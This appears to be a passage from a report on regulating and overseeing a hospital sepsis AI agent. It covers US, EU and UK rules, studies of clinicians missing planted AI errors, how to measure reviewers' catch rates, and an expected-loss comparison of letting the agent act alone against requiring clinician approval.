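The FDA's discussion paper is neither law nor guidance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper does not connect the two scales to the FDA's existing device classes or set the evidence required at each level of risk. In it, the FDA asks whether agents that plan and carry out several steps need extra oversight, but does not propose separate rules for them. The FDA received more than 500 comments, and commenters disagree about how to regulate these devices, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, director of the agency's digital health centre, told the news outlet STAT that the goal is formal guidance. Covington thinks that could take months or years.

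Two of the FDA's questions already matter to hospitals. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. More of an agent's faults would then surface on wards, and hospitals would need staff and data to find them. The FDA also asks how device makers should detect and respond to another company's updates to the underlying language model. Until there is a rule, a hospital can require its vendor by contract to give notice of such updates and to retest the agent before the updates reach patients.

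### Federal transparency rules are being cut back

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record software. Most hospitals need certified software to avoid lower Medicare payments, so ONC's criteria influence what vendors build. One of them covers decision support, including tools that learn from data to make predictions. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers that supplied such a tool as part of a certified record system had to give buyers some details of how they had designed and tested the tool, which officials called an "AI model card".

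ONC has removed this requirement. It published its final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and the rule takes effect on 28 December. The rule ends the model card and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. In other respects, the final rule is narrower than ONC's proposal. It removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria rather than the proposed 34, and keeps all those on privacy and security.

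The old requirement had gaps for proactive agents. It applied to tools that came with the certified record system, so a hospital that bought its agent separately could not rely on it. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, developers also decided for themselves whether a tool met the definition of predictive decision support. The criterion also requires the software to present its interventions while a user is interacting with it, which fits a warning on a doctor's screen better than an agent ordering a blood test while nobody is at the computer.

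Still, a hospital could previously ask for information that the vendor already had to prepare, and now it has to write that request into the contract. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers of predictive tools may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law. The contract should at least cover the patients in the training data, the agent's accuracy for groups such as dialysis patients, and the date of its last validation.

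ONC also declined to adopt wording clarifying that "access" and "use" in its rules on sharing health data include access and use by autonomous AI, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). The existing rules still apply to automated systems, and another proposal, HTI-6, may follow before the end of 2026.

### State laws on review and refusal

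Some states regulate the clinician who uses AI. A 2025 Texas law, SB 1188, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, but they must review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. The law is written for a practitioner using a tool, so it is less clear how it would apply to an agent that orders a lactate test on its own when the responsible doctor doesn't know about the order until morning.

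Other laws with similar aims do not apply to the ward agent. California's SB 1120 requires a licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary when a health insurer uses AI in its reviews, but it does not cover a hospital's sepsis software. Another California law, AB 3030, requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. That would matter if the agent wrote to patients or their families as well as to nurses.

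None of these three laws protects a nurse who rejects an agent's advice, but older nursing laws that don't mention AI may. Texas law bars employers from retaliating against a nurse who refuses to do something that would breach her professional duties, if she explains this when she refuses. A nurse told to follow a sepsis protocol and give fluids to a dialysis patient could have good grounds to use this protection. It may not cover ordinary disagreements, such as when a nurse postpones an alert that later proves right. State laws on AI change quickly, so a hospital with sites in several states should check the current text in each.

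### The European Union's two sets of rules

In Europe, the ward agent is a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by an independent organisation, called a notified body, before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when device law requires such an assessment, so it also covers the sepsis agent.

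Four articles of the AI Act set the duties that matter most on a ward. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who must comply | What the law requires | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12. Logging | Provider | The system automatically records events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation | A log shows when the agent placed a lactate order |
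| 13. Information | Provider | Instructions explain the system's purpose, accuracy, limits, foreseeable risks and oversight measures, and how to interpret its output | The hospital learns how accurate the agent is, where appropriate for particular groups of patients |
| 14. Human oversight | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | People can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it | A nurse can cancel the order and halt the agent |
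| 26. Use | Deployer | The hospital follows the instructions, assigns competent overseers, monitors the system, reports serious incidents, keeps logs for at least six months, and informs workers before it introduces the system | Named staff oversee the agent on each shift |

Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not require a person to approve each action. A hospital could therefore argue that a cancel button is enough for a blood test. The argument is much weaker for fluids, which may have entered the patient's vein before anyone presses the button.

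Article 26 also requires overseers to have the necessary training, authority and support. A hospital could not meet this requirement by naming a nurse who has no authority to object to an order.

These duties do not yet apply to the ward agent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment moved the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. High-risk systems that the Act lists by use must comply from 2 December 2027. That list includes emergency patient triage, so an agent that also ranked patients in an emergency department might have to comply sooner.

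Some agents may not meet the new standard in August 2028, because the Act's grace period for systems already on the market can last until the provider significantly changes the design. An agent bought in 2027 could run for years without the logs that Article 12 requires unless the hospital asks for them in the contract. Public hospitals should also check the Act's separate deadline for systems that public authorities use.

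The Omnibus softened the AI literacy duty, which already applies. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, and must now take measures to support its development. A short online course might meet this requirement, but completing one would not show that a nurse can recognise a wrong sepsis alert.

The relationship between the AI Act and device law is still unsettled. Both apply for now, but the Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit duties under the Act where device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Parts of the AI Act could therefore change again before they apply to the ward agent.

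### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates a sepsis agent under its own medical device rules. In England, the NHS safety standard DCB0160 also requires organisations that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and prepare a safety case. The standard is older than these agents and sets no limit on autonomous action, but the hazard log is a natural place to record what could happen if the agent started fluids for a dialysis patient.

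### The five behaviours under each set of rules

The table applies the American and European rules to the ward agent. In the EU column, device law applies now, while the AI Act's duties are already law but don't take effect until August 2028.

| What the agent does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | **Guidance:** the function that watches for sepsis is a device if it can raise an alert. **Unsettled:** how the FDA would assess a decision not to alert | **Law:** the agent is high-risk even when it does nothing visible. **Unsettled:** whether its log must include decisions to stay silent |
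| Messages the nurse | **Guidance:** a device; the FDA names sepsis alerts as an example | **Law:** the instructions must explain how to interpret the alert and how accurate the agent is |
| Drafts a lactate order | **Guidance:** a list of standard orders is exempt. **Unsettled:** a single draft prompted by suspected sepsis, though probably part of the device | **Law:** the clinician must be able to disregard the draft |
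| Places the lactate order | **Law:** the exemption covers recommendations, so it is unlikely to cover this. **Unsettled:** what evidence the FDA would require | **Law:** staff must be able to reverse the order and stop the agent; the Act does not require prior approval. **Unsettled:** whether a cancel button is enough |
| Starts intravenous fluids | **Law:** as for placing the lactate order. **Unsettled:** the discussion paper suggests closer scrutiny because errors do more harm | **Law:** oversight must match the higher risk, and device law may put the agent in a stricter class. **Unsettled:** whether any safeguard short of prior approval would suffice |

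American regulators assess each function, while in Europe the intended purpose of the whole product largely determines its class. A European vendor that adds automatic fluids to a sepsis alert may therefore need a new assessment of the entire agent. In both places, the hospital should ask for the intended-use wording that the regulator or notified body reviewed and compare it line by line with the permitted scope. If the wording covers only alerts but the scope includes placing orders, the hospital should remove ordering from the scope until the vendor has authorisation for it.

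## Testing whether human review catches errors

When a sepsis agent drafts an order and waits for approval, the patient depends on the reviewer to catch any mistake. If the reviewer accepts nearly every draft, the result differs little from letting the agent place orders itself, except that the orders carry a clinician's name. A hospital therefore needs to know its catch rate, the share of the agent's wrong proposals that human reviewers reject or correct. In experiments with planted errors, doctors and nurses have often missed half or more of them.

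### How a reviewer comes to accept a wrong draft

Suppose the agent drafts an order for intravenous fluids for a patient with a fever and low blood pressure, but misses a note that the patient is on dialysis. The doctor reads "possible sepsis, fluids recommended" before opening the chart, so she looks for signs of infection and finds them. She would have to read older notes to find a reason against fluids, while accepting the draft takes one click. The agent's last forty drafts were fine, so she accepts this one too, without feeling careless.

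Automated cues appear to make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they already have, according to aviation research cited in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

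In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

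Automation bias is partly a problem of attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it in 2010 to how people divide their attention between tasks. A nurse with six patients has good reasons to focus on other things, so a reminder to stay vigilant will probably not help much.

### Nurses and doctors who received wrong advice

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 68 professionals online, 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each read 21 short fictional cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, 10 correct and 11 deliberately wrong. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, a catch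 rate of 0.50.

Participants had reason to distrust the AI. It was wrong more than half the time, and after each case they learned whether it had been right and won or lost points for their decision. However, nurses don't usually make primary-care diagnoses, and there was no comparison group working without AI. Some participants may have accepted wrong advice because they didn't know the answer, rather than because they deferred to the software against their own judgement, though in a hospital the error would get through either way.

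Half the participants had only 45 seconds per case and accepted 51% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 49% among those without a time limit. The two groups saw different cases, so the comparison is weak, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, also describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. The FDA's assumption that time pressure worsens automation bias is plausible but less settled than its guidance implies.

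In the study that most closely resembles the use of a ward agent, participants had to recognise patients who were about to deteriorate. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) evaluated three kinds of AI support for this task, including combinations of recommendations and explanations, in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, and inaccurate ones sharply reduced it. Because nearly all of them were students, the result is better evidence about newly qualified nurses than about senior ones.

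Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

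*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed group's advice contained errors in only half of its cases, so if the other cases were unaffected, the average loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

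Reviewing a draft is closer to what ward staff would do than diagnosing a case with help. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. That would put the catch rate at about 25% to 35%, although 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Some evidently edited a draft but left the error in, so a log of edits is a poor measure of errors caught.

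Doctors do not always accept wrong advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale, while laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%. The article attributes this to the physicians' expertise. If that is right, reviewers are most reliable on questions they could have answered without the agent, and hospitals should be wary of asking junior staff to approve decisions they have never made themselves.

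*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate, and their confidence was not a reliable guide to which of their answers were right. Telling junior staff to ask for help when they feel unsure would therefore not be enough to catch errors.

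### Evidence closer to practice

Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients, so studies of clinical practice measure human review less directly. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted the machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. They caught about three quarters of the errors, a higher rate than most of the experiments found. One possible reason is that doctors can check the diagnosis against the tracing in seconds.

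There is also evidence that doctors in real consultations do not simply copy a language model's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A classifier could not tell the two sets apart better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. But they were checking for copying, not whether physicians caught mistakes, and the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot.

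In another randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of the model's responses. The cardiologists identified them in most cases, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. This is encouraging, but the 6.5% excludes any hallucinations they didn't notice.

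### Reviewers also reject good advice

A hospital has to count the correct drafts that reviewers reject as well as the errors they catch. A reviewer who rejected every draft would catch every error but make the agent useless. If a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis draft, the patient may wait longer for treatment.

In the study of mostly nurses, participants rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations (16%). Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing responses as rejections, including 26 to correct recommendations. Without the missing responses, the share falls to 13%. They also cite a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice but little on the AI overall. Specialists judging images in their own field may be more cautious reviewers than the mostly nurse sample.

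In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how often physicians corrected or introduced errors after seeing a language model's advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the model's answer with its sources and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

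Physicians failed to adopt a correct answer from the software about as often as they gave up a correct answer of their own. When the physician was wrong and the software right, the physician did not adopt the correct answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). When the physician was right and the software wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%).

An earlier trial found an even larger gap between how well the software performed alone and how much it helped doctors. Fifty physicians worked on written cases, half of them with a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Part of that gap may come from how the doctors used the chatbot rather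 than from their rejecting correct answers it gave them.

### What reviewing costs

Few studies have timed people who check machine output all day. *Implantable cardiac monitors* timed nine reviewers, seven of them nurses or technicians, who read heart tracings sent from patients' implants. They checked an average of 105 tracings an hour, or 34 seconds each, though the hourly rate ranged from 27 to 150 across hospitals. Monitoring 100 patients took about 23 minutes of work a day.

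A sepsis draft probably takes longer to review than a tracing, because the reviewer has to look at vital signs, laboratory results and notes. Suppose one nurse reviews the agent's drafts for several wards and receives 200 in a 12-hour shift. She would need almost two hours at 34 seconds each, or six hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each. If 20 of the drafts are wrong and she catches 60% of them, she catches 12 and misses eight. At two minutes a draft, each error caught takes about 33 minutes of nursing time.

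If the vendor improves the agent so that only four of the 200 drafts are wrong, fewer than two errors get through at the same catch rate, so patients are safer. But the nurse still spends six hours and 40 minutes reading, and she catches two or three errors instead of 12, which is nearly three hours of reading for each one. She also reads 49 good drafts for every bad one, which gives her reason to read less closely, so the catch rate could well fall as the agent gets better.

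The best evidence on time savings in practice comes from AI-drafted replies to patients. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that a New York University team followed more than 55,000 patient messages over ten months. Drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds a message, or 7%, but the mental effort of reviewing them may offset the gain, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

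Other findings are less favourable. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 portal conversations and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing AI drafts than writing their own replies (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few AI drafts, edited nearly all of those they sent, and did not consistently save time. Because a draft saves the most time when nobody reads it, a hospital that measures only the minutes saved cannot tell whether its staff are reviewing efficiently or have stopped reviewing.

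Human review does not automatically make a decision safer, and sometimes slows it down. In an experiment summarised in Gilbert + Tobin's *How typos can change your AI medical diagnosis*, radiologists with AI assistance took longer than those without it and made poor use of the AI's information. The researchers concluded that either the AI or the radiologist should decide each case alone. It would be rash to apply that conclusion to a sepsis ward, where a nurse can examine the patient and may know things that are not in the record.

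### What helps reviewers

The most obvious remedy is for people to form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Human-factors research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't remove it. The physicians in the dermatology study all committed to an answer first, and still gave up a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where the software was wrong. When they thought a cited source supported the wrong answer, they gave up theirs in 15 of 23 cases.

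Doctors may not always need to give their opinion before the AI does. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But this result is about overall performance, and an arrangement that helps on average can still let dangerous errors through.

Having the nurse form her own judgment first is difficult with a proactive agent, because its alert names the suspected problem before she has had a chance to think. The designers could have the agent show the abnormal readings and ask whether she suspects an infection before it shows its draft order. But this takes time, and delay harms patients with this condition. The extra step makes more sense for fluids, where accepting a wrong draft could injure the patient, than for a lactate test.

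Training probably helps less than hospitals hope. All the physicians in the 2025 trial took the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether the course made them better reviewers. It shows only that the course didn't make wrong advice harmless. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from AI support when they are also trained. Using good advice to improve a diagnosis is a different skill from rejecting bad advice, and ward staff should practise both in training.

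Warning signals did better in a direct test. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians reviewed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

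The true benefit could therefore be quite small, and because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light is also an automated judgement, so if the models that produce it make the same mistake as the agent, a green light could make a bad draft more convincing. A hospital should test how staff respond when the light is wrong before adopting such a signal.

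None of these trials tested a limit on the number of drafts a person reviews, but arithmetic and what psychologists know about attention make a strong case for one. If a ward caps checking at 30 minutes a shift and each draft takes two minutes, a nurse can review 15. Any further drafts should go to another reviewer, or the agent should produce fewer. Otherwise the nurse will have to read faster, and the hospital will be relying on a catch rate it measured when reviewers had more time per draft.

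### Measuring the catch rate on a ward

A hospital can't calculate its catch rate from a log of overrides, because nobody knows how many of the accepted drafts were wrong. It needs to test its own staff, working with its own agent, on cases where the right answer is known. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports the same argument from the nurse study's developers, that "it’s the joint human-machine capabilities that matter".

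Suppose nurses and doctors from the ward work through 850 simulated cases. The figures in the table are invented.

| Simulated case | Number | What staff do | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's draft is wrong | 200 | Reject or correct 120 | Catch rate 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67) |
| The agent's draft is right | 600 | Reject 60 | False rejections 0.10 (0.08 to 0.12) |
| The patient is deteriorating and the agent stays silent | 50 | Notice 20 in time | Missed cases noticed 0.40 (0.26 to 0.54) |

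Staff caught 120 of 200 errors, a catch rate of 0.60. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200), or 0.60 ± 0.07. If the same staff saw many more errors of this kind under the same conditions, they would plausibly catch between 53% and 67% of them.

The test should include patients for whom the agent produced no draft, because reviewing drafts can't reveal patients the agent missed. If nurses come to rely on the agent to spot sepsis, they may look less carefully at patients it hasn't flagged. Measuring only how often reviewers catch errors in drafts would not detect this.

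The interval is also too narrow if a few people reviewed all the cases. Suppose ten nurses each reviewed 20 of the wrong drafts, and some were much better at catching errors than others. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per person and *ρ* measures how similar results from the same person are. With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the interval widens to about 0.48 to 0.72. Recruiting more nurses and giving each fewer cases would narrow it again.

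The average catch rate can hide a low catch rate for the most harmful errors. If 20 of the 200 wrong drafts recommended fluids for dialysis patients and staff caught only eight of those, the catch rate for that error would be 0.40, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. That estimate is too imprecise to rely on, but it is low enough to need attention. The hospital should plant more of the errors that could cause serious harm, even if they are rare in practice.

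A simulation may well overstate the catch rate. Staff know it is a test and expect to find mistakes. A quarter of the drafts in this example are wrong, while a live agent might be wrong once in fifty, so reviewers on the ward would have much less reason to look for errors. They would also have to review drafts at night and while patients are calling for them. Errors invented by a researcher may be easier to spot than the agent's own, so the test should include mistakes the agent has made with past patients.

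A simulation could also understate the share of errors that staff catch, because a nurse can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and either might reveal the error. But a hospital should assume by default that staff will catch fewer errors on the ward than in the simulation. It can check by adding a few test patients to the queue during ordinary shifts, if staff representatives agree and the software blocks the test patients' orders from reaching the laboratory or pharmacy.

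The acceptable catch rate depends on what the agent is drafting. At 0.60, eight of 20 wrong drafts in a shift would get through. A ward might accept eight unnecessary lactate tests but not eight wrong fluid orders, so the hospital needs a separate minimum catch rate for each permitted action.

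## Choosing between autonomous action and supervised suggestion

A hospital has to choose between autonomous action and supervised suggestion separately for each of the agent's tasks. Abu Dhabi's health regulator takes this approach in a framework for AI systems that do work normally reserved for licensed clinicians. According to Global Times' *The Department of Health* (2026), assessors would judge a system's competence at each clinical activity, and a wider scope would need stronger evidence. The framework requires physician oversight at every level, and later standards will set the thresholds.

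### Between approval and full autonomy

The hospital also has more than two options. The table shows four ways to handle a lactate order when the agent predicts that a patient needs one at 3 a.m.

| Arrangement | What happens to the order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | The agent drafts it, and nothing happens until a clinician accepts | The draft can sit unread |
| Delay with a veto | The agent announces it and places it after ten minutes unless someone objects | Silence counts as agreement, even if everyone was busy |
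| Notice and undo | The agent places it at once and tells the nurse, who can cancel it | The nurse may see the notice after a colleague has drawn the blood |
| Later sampling | The agent places it, and staff review a sample of its orders the following week | The review comes too late for this patient |

Only the approval-first option is supervised suggestion. The other three are autonomous action, even if a vendor says the veto keeps a human in the loop.

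If nobody responds to an agent's proposed test, the patient still gets it when staff only have a veto, but not when they must approve it. For a patient who may have sepsis, an unnecessary blood test is usually better than a missed one, so a veto is safer on a busy night. A veto is much more dangerous when the agent proposes fluids for a dialysis patient, who would receive them if nobody objected.

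A veto window also has to be long enough for someone to use it. The hospital can check how quickly nurses open the agent's messages at night. If half the messages stay unopened for more than ten minutes, a ten-minute window gives no protection in those cases.

Undoing an action is harder than cancelling an order. A nurse who stops an infusion can't take back the fluid that is already in the patient. The hospital should therefore judge whether an action is reversible based on what will have happened to the patient by the time a nurse is likely to notice.

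Reviewing a sample of the agent's actions afterward can find common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose the agent places 400 lactate orders a month and staff review 40 at random. If 5% of the orders are wrong, the reviewers should find about two, but there is a 13% chance that they find none. A fault that affects one order in 400 would probably not appear in the sample.

In April, the American Medical Association (AMA, 2026) received a proposed resolution that would go further than sampling. It called for regular meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations, including any delayed consequences. This would catch more of the rare faults but take considerable staff time.

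### The AMA's questions about authority

On 13 October 2026 the AMA released a governance framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. A legal summary co-written by Aarathi Kallur quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The framework has four questions for health care providers. One concerns who is responsible for outcomes, and the other three bear directly on how much an agent may do alone:

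- Function: what is the AI's task and intended use, for which patients and in what setting?
- Evidence and risk: what shows that the AI can do this, and what happens if it fails? Providers should look at performance, safety, clinical benefit, uncertainty and how well the evidence fits their own patients, and should look harder where failure would do more harm.
- Authority and oversight: what may the AI do, under what conditions, and with what human or institutional oversight?

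The AMA recommends returning to the questions about evidence and authority frequently, since the answers may change as the technology or its performance does.

For the ward agent, the answer to the question about function should be specific enough to test, such as "orders one lactate test for an adult on two named wards, at most once every six hours" rather than "detects sepsis". The evidence then has to be about that order. Evidence that the agent's alerts are accurate isn't a substitute, because the agent could be right that a patient has sepsis and still be wrong to order a test that a doctor sent to the laboratory an hour ago.

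The framework is voluntary and sets no requirements for doctors or developers, according to *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*, a briefing from the health policy organisation KFF. A hospital therefore has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough for each action. That decision depends mainly on how severe the harm from a wrong action would be, whether staff could reverse it in time, how urgent the action is, how often the agent is wrong, and how many of its errors reviewers catch.

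The severity of a harm is separate from whether it can be reversed. A needle prick can't be undone but does little harm, while an overdose may be very dangerous even though an antidote exists. The risk of severe harm that staff can't reverse is a reason to require approval before an agent acts, while urgency is a reason to let it act without waiting. How much waiting improves safety depends on how often reviewers catch the agent's mistakes. The reasons for and against waiting conflict most when an action is both urgent and dangerous, such as giving fluids to a patient whose blood pressure is falling.

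### Comparing the expected losses

The conflict is easier to see if we calculate how much worse each arrangement is, on average, than an ideal one in which every correct action happens immediately and no wrong action happens.

If the agent acts alone, patients lose only when it is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the action is right and *H* the harm if it is wrong. Then:

Expected loss from acting alone = (1 − *p*)*H*

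If the agent only suggests, reviewers stop some of the errors. They catch a share *c* of them, so the loss from wrong actions falls to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*H*. But review has its own costs. Reviewers reject a share *r* of the right suggestions, and each time the patient loses a benefit *B*. Waiting for approval costs *D* whenever the action is right, and each review takes staff time worth *R*. Altogether:

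Expected loss from suggesting = (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*H* + *p*(*rB* + *D*) + *R*

This example uses invented numbers and measures harm in arbitrary units. The agent is right 95% of the time (*p* = 0.95), and a wrong action causes 100 units of harm (*H*). Reviewers catch 60% of errors (*c* = 0.60) but reject 5% of right suggestions (*r* = 0.05), and each such rejection causes 20 units (*B*). Delay adds 1 unit (*D*) and review adds 0.5 (*R*).

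Acting alone then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5. Suggesting is slightly better, with an expected loss of 4.4. That total includes 0.05 × 0.40 × 100 = 2 for errors that get through review, 0.95 × (0.05 × 20 + 1) = 1.9 for correct actions that are rejected or delayed, and 0.5 for the review itself.

The two options are equally good when the harm that reviewers prevent, (1 − *p*)*cH*, equals the loss that review causes, *p*(*rB* + *D*) + *R*. Here 5*c* = 2.4, so the break-even catch rate is 0.48. If reviewers catch less than 48% of errors, requiring approval causes more loss than it prevents.

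The next table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| What changes | Acting alone | Suggesting | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 4.4 | Suggesting |
| A wrong action does less harm (*H* = 10) | 0.5 | 2.6 | Acting alone |
| Reviewers catch fewer errors (*c* = 0.40) | 5.0 | 5.4 | Acting alone |
| Delay costs more (*D* = 3) | 5.0 | 6.3 | Acting alone |
| The agent is more accurate (*p* = 0.99) | 1.0 | 2.9 | Acting alone |
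| The agent is more accurate, but errors do far more harm (*p* = 0.99, *H* = 1,000) | 10.0 | 6.5 | Suggesting |

When *H* is 10, the approval step isn't justified even if reviewers catch every error, because that would save only 0.5 and the review would cost 2.4. With the other numbers unchanged, approval is worthwhile only if a wrong action costs more than 80.

In the starting case, the two options are close enough that a hospital might not be able to tell which is better. The simulated test with ten nurses measured a catch rate of 0.60, but the interval ran from about 0.48, which is the break-even point, to 0.72. A hospital would need a larger test to be confident that approval was helping.

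The same formula applies to a veto. Suppose busy staff catch only 40% of errors during the veto period, but the delay and the review each add half as much loss. The expected loss is then 4.7, so a veto is worse than requiring approval but better than letting the agent act alone.

In the row with the low catch rate, letting the agent act without review has a lower loss than asking staff to check its suggestions, but the hospital can also improve the review or take the action away from the agent altogether. Suppose that, without the agent, staff would take the right action nine times out of ten, with a delay that carries a loss of 2, and would make no wrong orders of their own. The loss would be 0.95 × (0.1 × 20 + 2) = 3.8, less than with either use of the agent. These assumptions are generous to the staff, but the hospital should always include taking the action away from the agent in the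 comparison.

### What the calculation leaves out

An average can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose 5% of the patients are on dialysis and the agent is right for only 70% of them, compared with about 96.3% of the others. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. With the other starting numbers, the expected losses are very different for the two groups:

| Patients | Acting alone | Suggesting |
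|---|---|---|
| On dialysis | 30.0 | 13.9 |
| Not on dialysis | 3.7 | 3.9 |

For most patients, the options differ little. For dialysis patients, letting the agent act alone more than doubles the loss, so the hospital should set the agent's permitted scope separately for them. But a loss of 13.9 is still large, and it would be unfair to accept it for one group because the average looks good. The hospital may have to rule out the action for dialysis patients until the agent improves.

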